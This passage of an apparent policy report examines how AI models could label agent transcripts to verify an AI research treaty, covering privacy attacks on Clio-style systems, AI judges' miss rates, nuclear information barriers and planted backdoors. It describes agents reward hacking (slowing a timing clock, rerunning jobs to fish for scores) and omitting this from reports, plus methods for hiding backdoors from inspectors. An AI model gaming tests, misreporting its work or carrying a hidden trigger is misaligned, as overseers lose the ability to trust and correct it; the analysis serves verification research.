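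Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 conversations. The researchers chose the questions but saw only categories and percentages. Anthropic also gave the results to a team at Imperial College London, which spent two weeks trying to identify users. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the team identified nobody, though it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project from phrases in the description. Even this minor finding should concern a treaty host, because a description that reveals which tool people use could also reveal which training method they use.

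*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested Clio under more hostile conditions, with worse results. The researchers built a local copy of Clio and attacked it as an outsider who could add conversations to the data and read the published summaries. The targets were invented medical conversations, and the outsider knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom. Depending on which models ran the system, the attack revealed the patient's illness in up to 65% of cases, with almost no wrong answers. With Claude models, the strongest attack found the illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an outsider who guessed from the known facts. Larger collections were safer. Among 100,000 conversations, a version of the attack on the Claude system exposed only 2% of the targets, even though the outsider knew five symptoms, but every answer it gave was correct.

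In a separate test, Annamalai and colleagues gave the AI auditor 163 cluster descriptions from which they had extracted an illness. It flagged none of them and gave more than half a perfect score. Its stated reasons were that ages, genders and symptoms are common and that the descriptions contained no names. Although each detail was harmless alone, the combination pointed to one person. The leak check in the basic design would have the same weakness if it judged each phrase separately.

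Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, because an outsider would have to plant conversations without knowing when the company would take its sample or what the researchers would ask. Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious users already flood AI services with automated conversations. A treaty would strengthen their argument. The verifier would know the questions in advance, the agreed model might read every transcript instead of a sample, and an intelligence service could open customer accounts with the host's AI company to plant text. The service might also seek information more useful to it than a diagnosis, such as secret access keys. In a small test on invented coding requests, the attack recovered these keys from 56% of the conversations, though each request had told the assistant to reproduce the key exactly.

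Fixed labels would prevent much of this attack, since they leave no free text to hold the illness or the key. Annamalai and colleagues make this point about OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use, which sorts conversations with five classifiers and publishes only totals for groups of at least 100 users. But they add that some of the classifiers have as many as 333 labels, so a rare combination could identify a conversation. Five labels, each chosen from 333, can carry up to 42 bits, which is a good reason for a treaty to keep its list short.

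### Differential privacy hides the wrong thing

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions. A mathematical guarantee called differential privacy avoids that by adding random noise to the results. Let *x* and *x*′ be two collections of conversations that are identical except that one of them has an extra conversation. A procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *E*,

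Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*].

Adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Some versions also allow the limit to fail with a small probability, δ.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built *Urania*, a system like Clio with this guarantee. A model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Software counts the keywords in each cluster and adds noise, and a model then writes a summary from the most frequent keywords. This model never sees the conversations, so it can't quote secrets from them even if someone tricks it.

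The noise destroys a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues found that the private version kept 72% of the topics from an ordinary, non-private version at their weakest privacy setting, but only 8% at their strongest. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Noise does less damage when the questions are simple and the collection is large. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues at Google used Urania to sort 2.1 million conversations about making images and to answer yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about them (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, 2026). Their published statistics had a combined ε of at most 0.04.

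That guarantee would prevent a verifier from finding a single violation. Suppose an inspector raises an alarm whenever the published results look suspicious, which happens 1% of the time when the host has done nothing wrong. With an ε of 0.04, adding the pipeline transcript to the data could raise the chance of an alarm to at most 1.04%. The inspector would learn almost nothing about whether the run took place, because differential privacy is designed to hide any single conversation. Clio's minimum cluster size causes a similar problem, since a lone violation would fall below it.

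Differential privacy can also fail to protect the host. The guarantee covers one conversation at a time and weakens as the same information appears in more of them. For 1,000 conversations, an ε of 0.04 becomes 40, which gives no practical protection. A hospital patient who wrote one letter would be safe, but a training method that appeared in thousands of transcripts might show up clearly in the totals. Raising the minimum cluster size, as Anthropic plans to do, would not hide a method that hundreds of the host's own researchers use every day.

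Noisy totals would work better for the kind of computing cap Dean and Larsen discuss. A verifier could learn what share of agent runs involved research on training methods without learning about any particular run. The verifier needs a finding about each transcript to check a ban on specific experiments.

### A label with a reason

A bare compliance label is the safest output for the host because it reveals almost nothing, but for the same reason it is the hardest for the verifier to challenge. Anthropic met a mild version of this problem in its pilot, where a badly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories. The company admits that such errors are "hard to catch" because nobody can read the underlying conversations.

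US courts have long dealt with a similar problem under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold records that fall under one of nine exemptions, such as those for classified information, trade secrets and personal privacy. Someone who sues for the records can't easily dispute the agency's decision without seeing them. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. required the agency to provide an index that ties each withheld item to an exemption and explains why it applies. The person suing can use this "Vaughn index" to contest particular items, and a judge can look at the originals if necessary.

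A treaty could use a compact version, in which the agreed model attaches a reason from a fixed list to every label. The result for the pipeline case might be:

| Field | Value | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Restricted | 2.3 |
| Reason, from a list of 16 | Compares a new training method with an existing one | 4 |
| First and last entry, out of 600 | 281 to 320 | 17.5 |
| Computing used, from 8 ranges | 10 to 100 chip-hours | 3 |

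The total is about 27 bits, far closer to a bare label than to a summary. Most of it comes from the entry numbers, and rounding them to blocks of 20 would cut the total to about 18 bits. A verifier could look for a job of the right size in the computing records and ask the host to account for that part of the run. The host would reveal that someone had tested a training method, but not how the method worked or how much it helped.

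When Anthropic altered or removed clusters in its pilot, it similarly told the researchers which ones and gave a brief reason, such as that a description showed how users had got around Claude's safeguards. The changes affected fewer than 5% of the clusters in each study. The researchers had no judge to appeal to, so they had to take the reasons on trust.

Judges expect a Vaughn index to be specific and can reject one that only repeats the wording of the exemptions. A fixed list of reasons is weak by that standard because it consists entirely of stock phrases. If the reasons are too broad, the model will give "new method" for every restricted run and the verifier will learn little more than from the label, while a reason as narrow as "new attention layer" will show a rival where to look. The two sides would have to negotiate the list line by line and include "none of these" so that the model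 doesn't have to put an unfamiliar case in the wrong category.

Reasons would be most valuable on runs labelled "permitted", which have no equivalent in a Vaughn index. Suppose the agreed model overlooked the 40 entries in the pipeline transcript and cleared the whole run. If the label were only "permitted", the verifier would have no particular cause to object. If it were "permitted: no model training", the verifier could search the computing records and find that the same agent had used 16 chips for three hours to train two models.

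## How accurately AI models label and summarize long transcripts

Nobody knows how often an agreed model would overlook those 40 entries, because no treaty has defined the labels it would have to apply. But researchers have tested AI models on similar tasks, such as spotting cheating in agents' transcripts, and doctors have counted omissions in AI summaries of consultations.

To judge a model's labels, a verifier would need to know how often it labels a violation as permitted (a miss) and how often it labels permitted work as a violation (a false alarm). As with the State Department's cables, overall accuracy is a poor guide, because a model that labelled everything "permitted" would score well.

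### Labels checked against human judgement

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, using test conversations for a Singapore coffee brand. An AI judge graded each conversation, separate software decided whether the conversation passed, and people then read the conversations in full. In one batch, the automatic check caught two of the nine recurring problems people found. In another batch of 100 conversations, it flagged nothing, although the readers confirmed 23 separate defects.

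The AI judge performed better than these figures suggest. Across 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug 125 times. But the software that decided the outcome did not use those notes, and failed a conversation only when the agent crashed or broke a hard-coded rule. The judge also had only intent, brand voice and personalization as headings for its grades. Of its 114 notes about faulty order confirmations or shopping carts, it filed 113 under brand voice. Without a "none of these" entry in the treaty's list of reasons, the agreed model could likewise notice the pipeline agent's experiment but file it under the wrong reason, where inspectors would not look for it.

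Zhang and colleagues also report that the judge did worst when the evidence was spread over several messages, though this is based on a rough rating, not a count. In one conversation, a customer mentions a dairy allergy, then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent's confirmation looks fine to a reader who has forgotten what is in the cart. The pipeline violation is easy to miss for the same reason. A three-hour training job on 16 chips is unremarkable until the reader connects it with the new method the agent worked out several entries earlier.

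Other AI judges have flagged too much. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared an AI judge with human labels on 855 responses from agents that keep a memory of earlier work. The judge missed only two violations, but it raised 112 false alarms, mostly about confidentiality. It did well on emails from the energy company Enron and much worse on invented medical and registrar's records, where it flagged ordinary professional work. AI research is also specialized, so an agreed model might flag a lot of routine engineering because it looked unusual.

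Judging whether an answer is correct seems easier. For *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long data-analysis jobs, people checked 450 of an AI judge's decisions without knowing what it had decided. They disagreed with 22 of its 225 approvals and 9 of its 225 rejections. Even here, about one approval in ten was wrong, and under a treaty nobody looks at approved transcripts again.

The published test most similar to labeling transcripts for a treaty is from METR (2025), which built MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts from software and research tasks, and had people review 2,690 of them. METR then asked AI models to find reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by breaking its rules, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. METR's staff could check false alarms on about 5% of harmless runs. At that false-alarm rate, the best models caught 87% of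 the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

The table gives both error rates for METR's test and for *Remembering More, Risking More*, whose false-alarm rates are calculated from its published counts.

| Test | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| METR, reward hacking | 13% | 5% |
| METR, sandbagging | 22% | 5% |
| *Remembering More*, Enron emails | 0% | about 1% |
| *Remembering More*, medical records | 0% | about 17% |
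| *Remembering More*, registrar's records | 4% | about 29% |

METR's models read each transcript in chunks, each starting with a copy of the transcript's first five messages. In the pipeline case, every chunk would therefore include the employee's instruction, but a break between two chunks could separate the agent's idea from the experiment that tested it. Some of the misses had nothing to do with length. One agent, told to make a program faster, instead made the clock that timed it run 1,000 times slower. A comment in the code described the trick. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of zero out of ten and described the agent's changes as "valid algorithmic optimizations".

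A treaty model could do better than METR's, because METR put little effort into its prompts and its best reader was GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have overtaken. But it could also do worse, because most of METR's sandbagging examples came from agents that had been told to sandbag, and many were obvious. METR warns that an agent better at hiding its intentions would be harder to catch.

METR found that hiding the agents' written reasoning from the AI reader made little difference to its detection of reward hacking, probably because the cheating also appears in the code, but did hurt its detection of sandbagging. METR had only a few examples for this comparison. The reward hacking result is encouraging for a research ban because a test of a new training method also leaves code and a training job behind, so the agreed model could often find it even if the agent's reasoning were terse or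 missing.

Governments already use tools of this kind. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* (2026) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation used them to find agents cheating in its tests. The center also contributed, with the UK AI Security Institute and others, to a guide called *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). The guide reports that AI readers show more promise with explicit signs than with subtle ones. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues also searched 1,247 transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" to find agents that had refused to do a task. The searches found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many different ways. So treaty verifiers couldn't avoid the errors of AI readers by using simple software like this instead.

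### Getting the same label twice

Even a model that is usually right may change its answer when someone repeats or rewords the question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every try. The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was about 8 percentage points for the most consistent model and 80 for the least consistent.

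These figures don't apply directly to transcripts. Kelly and colleagues began with questions that at least one model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, whereas transcripts are mostly text. But transcripts are far longer than those questions, and the right label is less obvious.

Treaty labels need to be consistent for reasons that don't apply to most uses of AI. If two companies ran the same experiment and only one was labeled "restricted", that company's government would suspect bias, and it would be hard to prove otherwise. A verifier might also want to check a label by running the agreed model again. If the model could give a different answer to the same text, a mismatch wouldn't prove tampering. Engineers could remove the randomness from the model's output so that identical text always gets the same label, but two transcripts that differ by a few words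 could still get different labels.

A host could also exploit the model's inconsistency by submitting several versions of the same transcript. Suppose the model catches a certain violation 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. A host that submitted 14 slightly different versions would have about a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of getting "permitted" at least once. The agreement would therefore have to limit each run to one submission.

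The agreed model could instead read each transcript several times, including copies with harmless changes of wording, and return "needs review" whenever its answers differed. Dubois and colleagues similarly suggest using several AI judges to find cases that are hard to classify. Repeated readings would send to review some cases that the model would otherwise miss, but they would require more computing and more work for people. They wouldn't help when the model made the same mistake every time.

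### What summaries leave out

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted omissions in notes that a language model wrote from transcripts of primary-care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each on 25 transcripts, producing 450 notes. Two doctors compared every note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

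The notes left out 1,712 clinically relevant sentences, or 3.45% of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. The doctors judged that 286 of these omissions could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Unsupported statements were less common, at 1.47% of the sentences in the notes, but nearly half of them were serious.

The 3.45% makes the notes look more complete than they were, because the total includes sentences that no doctor would have wanted in a note. The model left out nearly four relevant sentences per note and made about two serious omissions for every three notes. Doctors may do no better, since Asgari and colleagues cite studies in which notes written by people averaged at least one error and four omissions.

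Changing the prompt greatly affected the number of serious omissions. It fell from 24 to 10 when the researchers revised the template and the style rules, but rose to 47 when the model first had to break the consultation down into a list of facts, although that step might be expected to help. The two sides in a treaty would therefore have to agree on the exact prompt as well as the model, and test them together.

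Results also vary widely between studies. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for research on medical summaries, gives reported rates of invented content ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 studies, only two of which tested their models on data from outside the institutions that developed them. An agreed model that did well on one company's transcripts might do much worse on another's.

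A good template would probably also help with agent transcripts. Asgari and colleagues told their model to write "not mentioned" or "unknown" where the transcript had no information. A treaty template could similarly require answers to questions such as whether the agent trained a model, on how many chips, and whether it deleted any code. The agreed model would then have to address the pipeline agent's experiment, which it might otherwise omit as unimportant.

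The percentages from the medical consultations don't apply directly to treaty summaries. The consultations averaged about 110 sentences, whereas the pipeline transcript has 600 entries. At 100 words an entry, a 150-word summary would be 0.25% of the transcript's length, so its quality would depend almost entirely on what the model selects as relevant. A doctor can also correct a bad note from memory before signing it, but a treaty verifier didn't witness the events and can't check the summary that way. Treaty summaries are also supposed to omit secrets, so a reviewer counting omissions would first have to separate the proper ones from the mistakes.

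### Why the agent shouldn't summarize its own work

The easiest summary to get would be the final answer that the working agent already writes. But the pipeline agent's answer didn't mention its experiment, and real agents have left out equally important facts.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each received 3,000 chip-hours to invent a better way of training a model. Neither came close to a recent method that human researchers had developed. Both then repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

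Both reports also made the methods look newer and more useful than they were. Owen and Bye don't know how much of this was deliberate and how much was confusion. They note that the reports weren't directly untrue. This makes such errors a problem for a verifier, who could have checked every sentence of Sol's report without learning about the reruns, which were plain from the transcript.

These agents were trying to look successful, but an agent that had done restricted research might instead understate what it did. Epoch AI's test did not include such an agent. Either motive is a good reason to have a separate model read the whole transcript and check the agent's final answer against it.

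### Ten thousand flags and 95 violations

Even low error rates can produce many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose the agreed model reads a million transcripts, 100 of which record violations. If it catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted work, it will flag 95 real violations and about 10,000 transcripts of permitted work. These rates are hypothetical, and METR's models did worse on both.

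The model flags 95 of the 100 violations. It also flags 9,999 (1%) of the 999,900 permitted transcripts. Fewer than 1% of the 10,094 flagged transcripts are violations.

In general, let *p* be the share of transcripts that record a violation, *s* the share of violations the model catches, and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are genuine is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is very small, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the catch rate, as the table shows for the same million transcripts.

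| Violations caught | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 87% (METR, reward hacking) | 5% | 87 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

A flag is therefore a reason to look further, but very weak evidence of cheating. Imposing penalties based on flags alone would punish about 105 permitted runs for every real violation.

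People could review 10,094 flags, but it would take a sizeable staff. At half an hour per flag, the review would take about 5,000 hours, or 126 forty-hour weeks. If agent runs lasted an hour on average, a laboratory of 1,000 researchers working at OpenAI's reported rate would produce a million transcripts in about three weeks, so it would need around 40 full-time reviewers to keep up.

The host would object more strongly to the exposure than to the cost. If reviewers had to read the transcript behind each flag, they would open 9,999 permitted transcripts to find 95 violations, and the filter exists to prevent that exposure. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, recommend keeping misses as low as possible when looking for rare events, because people can easily check the flagged cases. Their example is an agent that deletes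 a database, which a reviewer can confirm almost at a glance. Deciding whether a training method is new, however, takes an expert, and a treaty verifier may not be allowed to see the method.

A second automatic check would reduce the number of flags that people have to review. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would keep about 90 of the 95 true flags and 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be genuine. But a second check by the same model or a similar one would repeat many of the same mistakes. Computing records are more independent evidence. If the agreed model flagged a maintenance run as a test of a training method, but the records showed that the agent had not started a training job, the flag would probably be false.

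Following up on flagged transcripts would not find the five violations that the model missed. Verifiers could estimate how many violations were missed only by checking a sample of the transcripts labelled "permitted". Zhang and colleagues point out that the usual statistical correction for an imperfect detector fails when the detector flags nothing, so a report of zero violations would be hard to interpret without such a sample. The 6% error that Dean and Larsen consider achievable could not replace the sample, because it applies to shares of computing, not to missed violations.

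### When the rule is unclear

Some wrong labels would result from vague wording in the agreement. Suppose it bans "new training methods" without defining them, and the pipeline agent's method combines two techniques that the company had used separately for years, or closely resembles one that a university had published. The agreed model could reasonably label the run either way, and a better model wouldn't help, because the agreement doesn't specify which methods count as new.

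METR had a milder form of this problem. It counted a transcript as positive if the agent attempted the behavior, which it admits can be "ambiguous or up to interpretation". Its published error rates therefore measure agreement with human reviewers whose judgements were sometimes debatable.

The treaty parties could distinguish model errors from errors caused by an unclear rule by having experts from both sides label the same transcripts independently. If the experts agreed with each other but not with the model, the model would be wrong. If they disagreed with each other, the negotiators would need to clarify the rule. The experts would need invented transcripts or old ones that the host was willing to release.

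Dean and Larsen's definition of capabilities work includes generating or filtering data. The pipeline agent was assigned to speed up software that cleans documents, and the first thing it rewrote was a filter. Under a ban with that wording, the whole run might count as restricted, including the 560 entries of maintenance. Dean and Larsen think the exact boundary matters little as long as the definition covers all work with a large effect on capabilities. That is reasonable for a cap on computing, where a company can count some harmless work toward its total. Under a ban, a broad definition would make the company stop the harmless work or defend it.

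Negotiators could write narrower rules from a list of specific activities. Epoch AI has published a first attempt at such a list, which sorts more than sixty AI research and development tasks into six categories, though it was written to track automation rather than to draw legal lines. Each host could also deposit a description of the training methods it used before the agreement, so that the agreed model could compare the methods in a transcript against it. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reader needs the full instructions and constraints to classify reward hacking. Judging whether a method is new to the company also requires context, which the transcript alone cannot provide. The agent's own opinion would be unreliable, given how Sol and Fable 5 described their methods.

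Some cases would remain doubtful however the rule was worded. Article IX of the MIRI draft covers projects that are "difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research" and would place resident auditors in some of them. Similarly, an AI filter should label a case "needs review" when either the rule or the evidence is unclear. If the two governments then decided the case and recorded their reasons, the agreed model could apply their decision to similar cases.

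## Who certifies the model, and against what

Both sides have to accept the agreed model before it reads any transcripts. The host has to be confident that it won't leak any secrets, and the verifier has to be confident that it won't overlook any violations. These demands conflict, because the less the model reports, the better it protects the host's secrets and the less the verifier learns. Either side could also benefit from a hidden flaw, which might make the model miss a cheating host's violations or leak secrets to a spying verifier.

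The host and the verifier would check the model against different standards. The host would list its secrets and test whether the permitted output could reveal any of them. The verifier would prepare invented transcripts containing violations and count how many violations the model caught. Ordinary accuracy tests, such as METR's, measure unintentional mistakes, but certification also has to cover the possibility that someone built the model to fail on purpose.

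### Pass-or-fail lights for nuclear warheads

Arms-control researchers have worked on a very similar problem since about 1990. A warhead's radiation shows how much plutonium it contains and in what mix of isotopes. Inspectors need some of this information to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but they could use the rest to work out its design. The proposed solution is an information barrier, a sealed system that takes the measurements, compares them with agreed thresholds and shows only pass or fail.

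*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) says that the host "certifies" that the information barrier protects its secrets, while the inspecting party "authenticates" it, which means confirming that the result reflects what is in the box. Either task is fairly easy alone, but doing both is hard because each party wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private. The host could use that last turn to rig the lights that show the result, and the inspectors could use it to add a hidden recorder.

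The host usually has the advantage because the inspection takes place on its territory. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) quotes the Princeton professor Alexander Glaser on a country that controls the weapon, the machine and the room: "you can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

The most serious attempt between rivals was the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began in 1996 to let the agency check plutonium from dismantled weapons. Shea (2001), who headed the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that the parties considered every possible way of measuring the plutonium and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They settled on a barrier that would show only whether each measurement was above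 or below a reference value. The host country would build each device, and its security officials would check it for leaks. This ruled out the IAEA's normal methods of authentication, and Shea called authentication the agency's "most challenging" task.

Russian engineers in Sarov built one such device, the AVNG, and demonstrated it to American observers in June 2009. *AVNG system objectives and concept* (Razinkov et al., 2010) describes green and red lights that showed whether an object contained plutonium, whether it held more than 2 kg of it, and whether its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1.

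*AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) describes how observers who had to stay outside the secure area gained confidence in the device's lights. The device had an open mode, which displayed full measurements of unclassified samples, and a secret mode, which displayed only the lights. The computer that took the measurements received no signal about which mode was on, so nobody could program it to measure honestly in one mode and cheat in the other. The observers chose which certified plutonium sample the device would measure next and watched the tests on video. To check that the video was not an old recording, they telephoned requests for someone to wave at the camera and handed over objects, such as an airline baggage tag, that had to appear in that day's recording. The paper concludes that such measures add confidence but generally don't make it absolute.

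By then the Trilateral Initiative had been over for seven years. New administrations in Washington and Moscow had decided, in Shea's later words, to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), published by the Vienna disarmament center VCDNP, reports that the states were supposed to negotiate agreements with the IAEA next but never did. The parties had also not worked out how one of them could authenticate a device without making the others trust it less.

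### Joint design and random selection

MacArthur and colleagues propose a way around the problem of the last private look. The two parties design the barrier together, and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspectors then pick one copy at random to use and at least one other to take home and examine as thoroughly as they like.

Suppose the host supplies ten units and has secretly rigged five. If the inspectors use one and dismantle another, the host succeeds only when they use a rigged unit and dismantle a clean one, which happens 28% of the time (5/10 × 5/9). Half the time, they dismantle a rigged unit and can find the tampering. If they dismantle three units instead of one, the host's chance of success falls to 6%. But these odds hold only if each side can guard the units between the draw and the inspection, and MacArthur and colleagues admit that the practical side of random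 selection is not well understood.

Britain and Norway have worked on joint design since 2007, in a much friendlier setting. Hoibraten (2011), in *UK Norway Vertic Collaboration*, describes two prototypes, one from each country, that followed the same agreed design. According to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010), Norway played the nuclear power and Britain the inspector in the first field test, in June 2009.

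A later version of the barrier checks whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes is above a threshold. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that it worked in the laboratory. Engineers wrote its software in both a high-level and a low-level programming language to learn which would be easier to authenticate. The two governments still describe the barrier as a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection. Part of the difficulty comes from outside the device. In a 2010 exercise, the host refused to discuss how its warhead containers were built, and the inspectors did not know whether their construction could cause a false reading on the radiation detector.

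Kütt and Glaser (2019) concluded in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that no barrier had satisfied both host and inspector after thirty years of research. They built a prototype around the Apple IIe, a home computer from the 1980s. Its 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped the entire circuit. The chip's age is also an advantage. Nobody had planned these warhead inspections when it was designed in the 1970s, so its designers had no reason to hide a flaw in it for cheating at them.

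### A model has too many parts to inspect

An AI model is in one respect easier to certify than a radiation detector. Two detectors may differ inside, but copies of a model's weights are identical, which anyone can confirm by comparing short digital fingerprints of the files. The host and the verifier could each keep a copy and examine it for months, so neither would need to be the last to inspect it in private. Proving that the approved copy is the one that later ran is a separate problem.

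The chips that run the model are harder to check. Harack and colleagues know of no way to check a finished advanced chip without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. A verifier who dismantled a randomly chosen chip and found no alterations would therefore have limited evidence about the others. Random selection would still make cheating risky if the host had to alter many chips, but not if one altered chip was enough.

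The host's demand carries over from the nuclear case fairly well if the output is a compliance label. The host is protected mainly by the software that blocks everything except the permitted labels, which could be short enough for both sides to read line by line. Harack and colleagues note that in a trusted execution environment, both sides can see the code before it runs. The host would need to understand the model itself only if the model wrote summaries or redacted text, because the wording could conceal a secret.

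The verifier gets no such help, because its demand depends on the model's judgement. MacArthur and colleagues want each party to reject any "black box", meaning any element of the design that it doesn't fully understand. A large model fails this rule because nobody fully understands it, including the company that trained it. A model with a trillion weights has more than 200 million of them for every transistor in the 6502. Nobody chose those weights one by one, so there is no blueprint to compare them with. The task is also much less definite, since "a new training method" may have several meanings, unlike "more than 2 kg of plutonium".

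Certifiers could copy part of the AVNG's open mode by running the model on invented transcripts and inspecting its full reasoning, then letting it release only labels for real ones. The invented transcripts would serve the same purpose as the plutonium samples, some of which Shea's team wanted to pass and others to fail. The AVNG's designers could keep the measuring computer from receiving any sign of a test, but a language model reads the whole transcript and may recognize from the text that it was invented. Scher notes that researchers lack evaluation methods that stay reliable as models get better at recognizing tests. Old transcripts that the host agreed to release would be more convincing test material, although the host would know which ones they were.

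### Failures planted in training

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a host might want the agreed model to label a run "permitted" whenever a certain string appeared in a file name. The model would otherwise perform normally and pass its accuracy tests.

Testing is unlikely to find such a trigger by chance. If the trigger were a string of 24 random lower-case letters and digits, a random guess would match it about once in 2 × 10³⁷ tries. But anyone who saw a simple password like this in one transcript could copy it.

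*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a saboteur can plant a backdoor in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories, as a labelling model does). The saboteur adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can check. An input with a valid signature gets whatever answer the saboteur wants, and every other input gets the normal answer.

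Assuming digital signatures are secure, no efficient tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers will find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing some signed inputs doesn't help the tester sign a new one. Further training may not remove the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to make it survive the usual training method.

This first proof applies to testers who can't look inside the model. An inspector with the weights might notice the mechanism that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a second proof, in which the inspector has the full model and its training data and still can't efficiently tell whether the model has a backdoor. The saboteur trains the model correctly on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from.

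The second proof covers two simple kinds of model, one that uses random Fourier features (randomly chosen wave patterns) and a neural network with a single hidden layer. For the first, it assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard to solve efficiently. For the second, it assumes the same about finding a pattern hidden in random data. The proof shows that inspecting a model's weights doesn't, in general, guarantee that the model has no backdoor, even if it is far simpler than an agreed model would be. It doesn't show that a large language model can hide a backdoor from someone who has its weights.

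A saboteur who couldn't touch the training program might poison the training data instead. For example, an intelligence service could publish web pages in which a rare phrase always appears next to the verdict "permitted", and hope that the developer collects those pages. Goldwasser and colleagues thought poisoning was more likely to be detected, because researchers had already found statistical traces of it inside models.

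*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on backdoors planted through poisoned training data. If the trigger rule reaches the model only through labelled examples, training has to learn the rule from those examples. An inspector with the same number of examples could learn it by running the same training, so an attacker could not plant a rule that is too hard for that inspector to learn.

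Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attacker's and inspector's success rose together. When recovering the key meant solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance. The result is encouraging for verifiers, but it assumes that the inspector has the full weights and already holds enough examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. A certifier would lack those examples, which Kaneko says come in practice from deliberate attacks by testers or from investigations after something has gone wrong.

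Inspectors can also search a model's internals for likely triggers, a technique called trigger inversion. In Kaneko's tests on one family of triggers, the inspector could recover moderately complex rules from examples found this way, but needed more examples for more complex rules. The proof doesn't cover a backdoor written directly into the weights or planted through the random numbers.

These results are a reason for a treaty to require certifying the training as well as the finished model. Both sides could approve the data and code and generate the random numbers for training together. They could use a coin-flipping protocol, in which each side locks in a secret number before seeing the other's, and software combines the two so that neither side controls the result. Goldwasser and colleagues list this among the possible remedies, but warn that proving the training was done correctly takes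 far more work than the training itself. They add that this remedy works best when the training procedure is standard and the developer supplies only computing power. A leading AI developer also supplies expertise, and could hide a flaw in its choices.

### Whose model to use

The two states could certify the model themselves. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) covers 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms-control treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international body in 47% of cases. A US–China agreement would therefore probably leave each government to certify its own half, while a wider one might create a joint inspectorate. In either case, the parties would first have to choose a model.

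An open-weight model, which anyone can download, would allow the most scrutiny. Experts from both sides and from neutral countries could study it in their own countries with no limit on time or access. The parties could also follow Kütt and Glaser's reasoning and choose a model published before anyone proposed the treaty, when its developer had less reason to plant a flaw. But experts can't tell from the weights how the developer trained the model, and the developer may be based in one of the rival states. A host could also search its own copy in private for inputs that fool the model, as Shumailov and colleagues point out. An older model would also have been trained on less of the research it was supposed to recognize.

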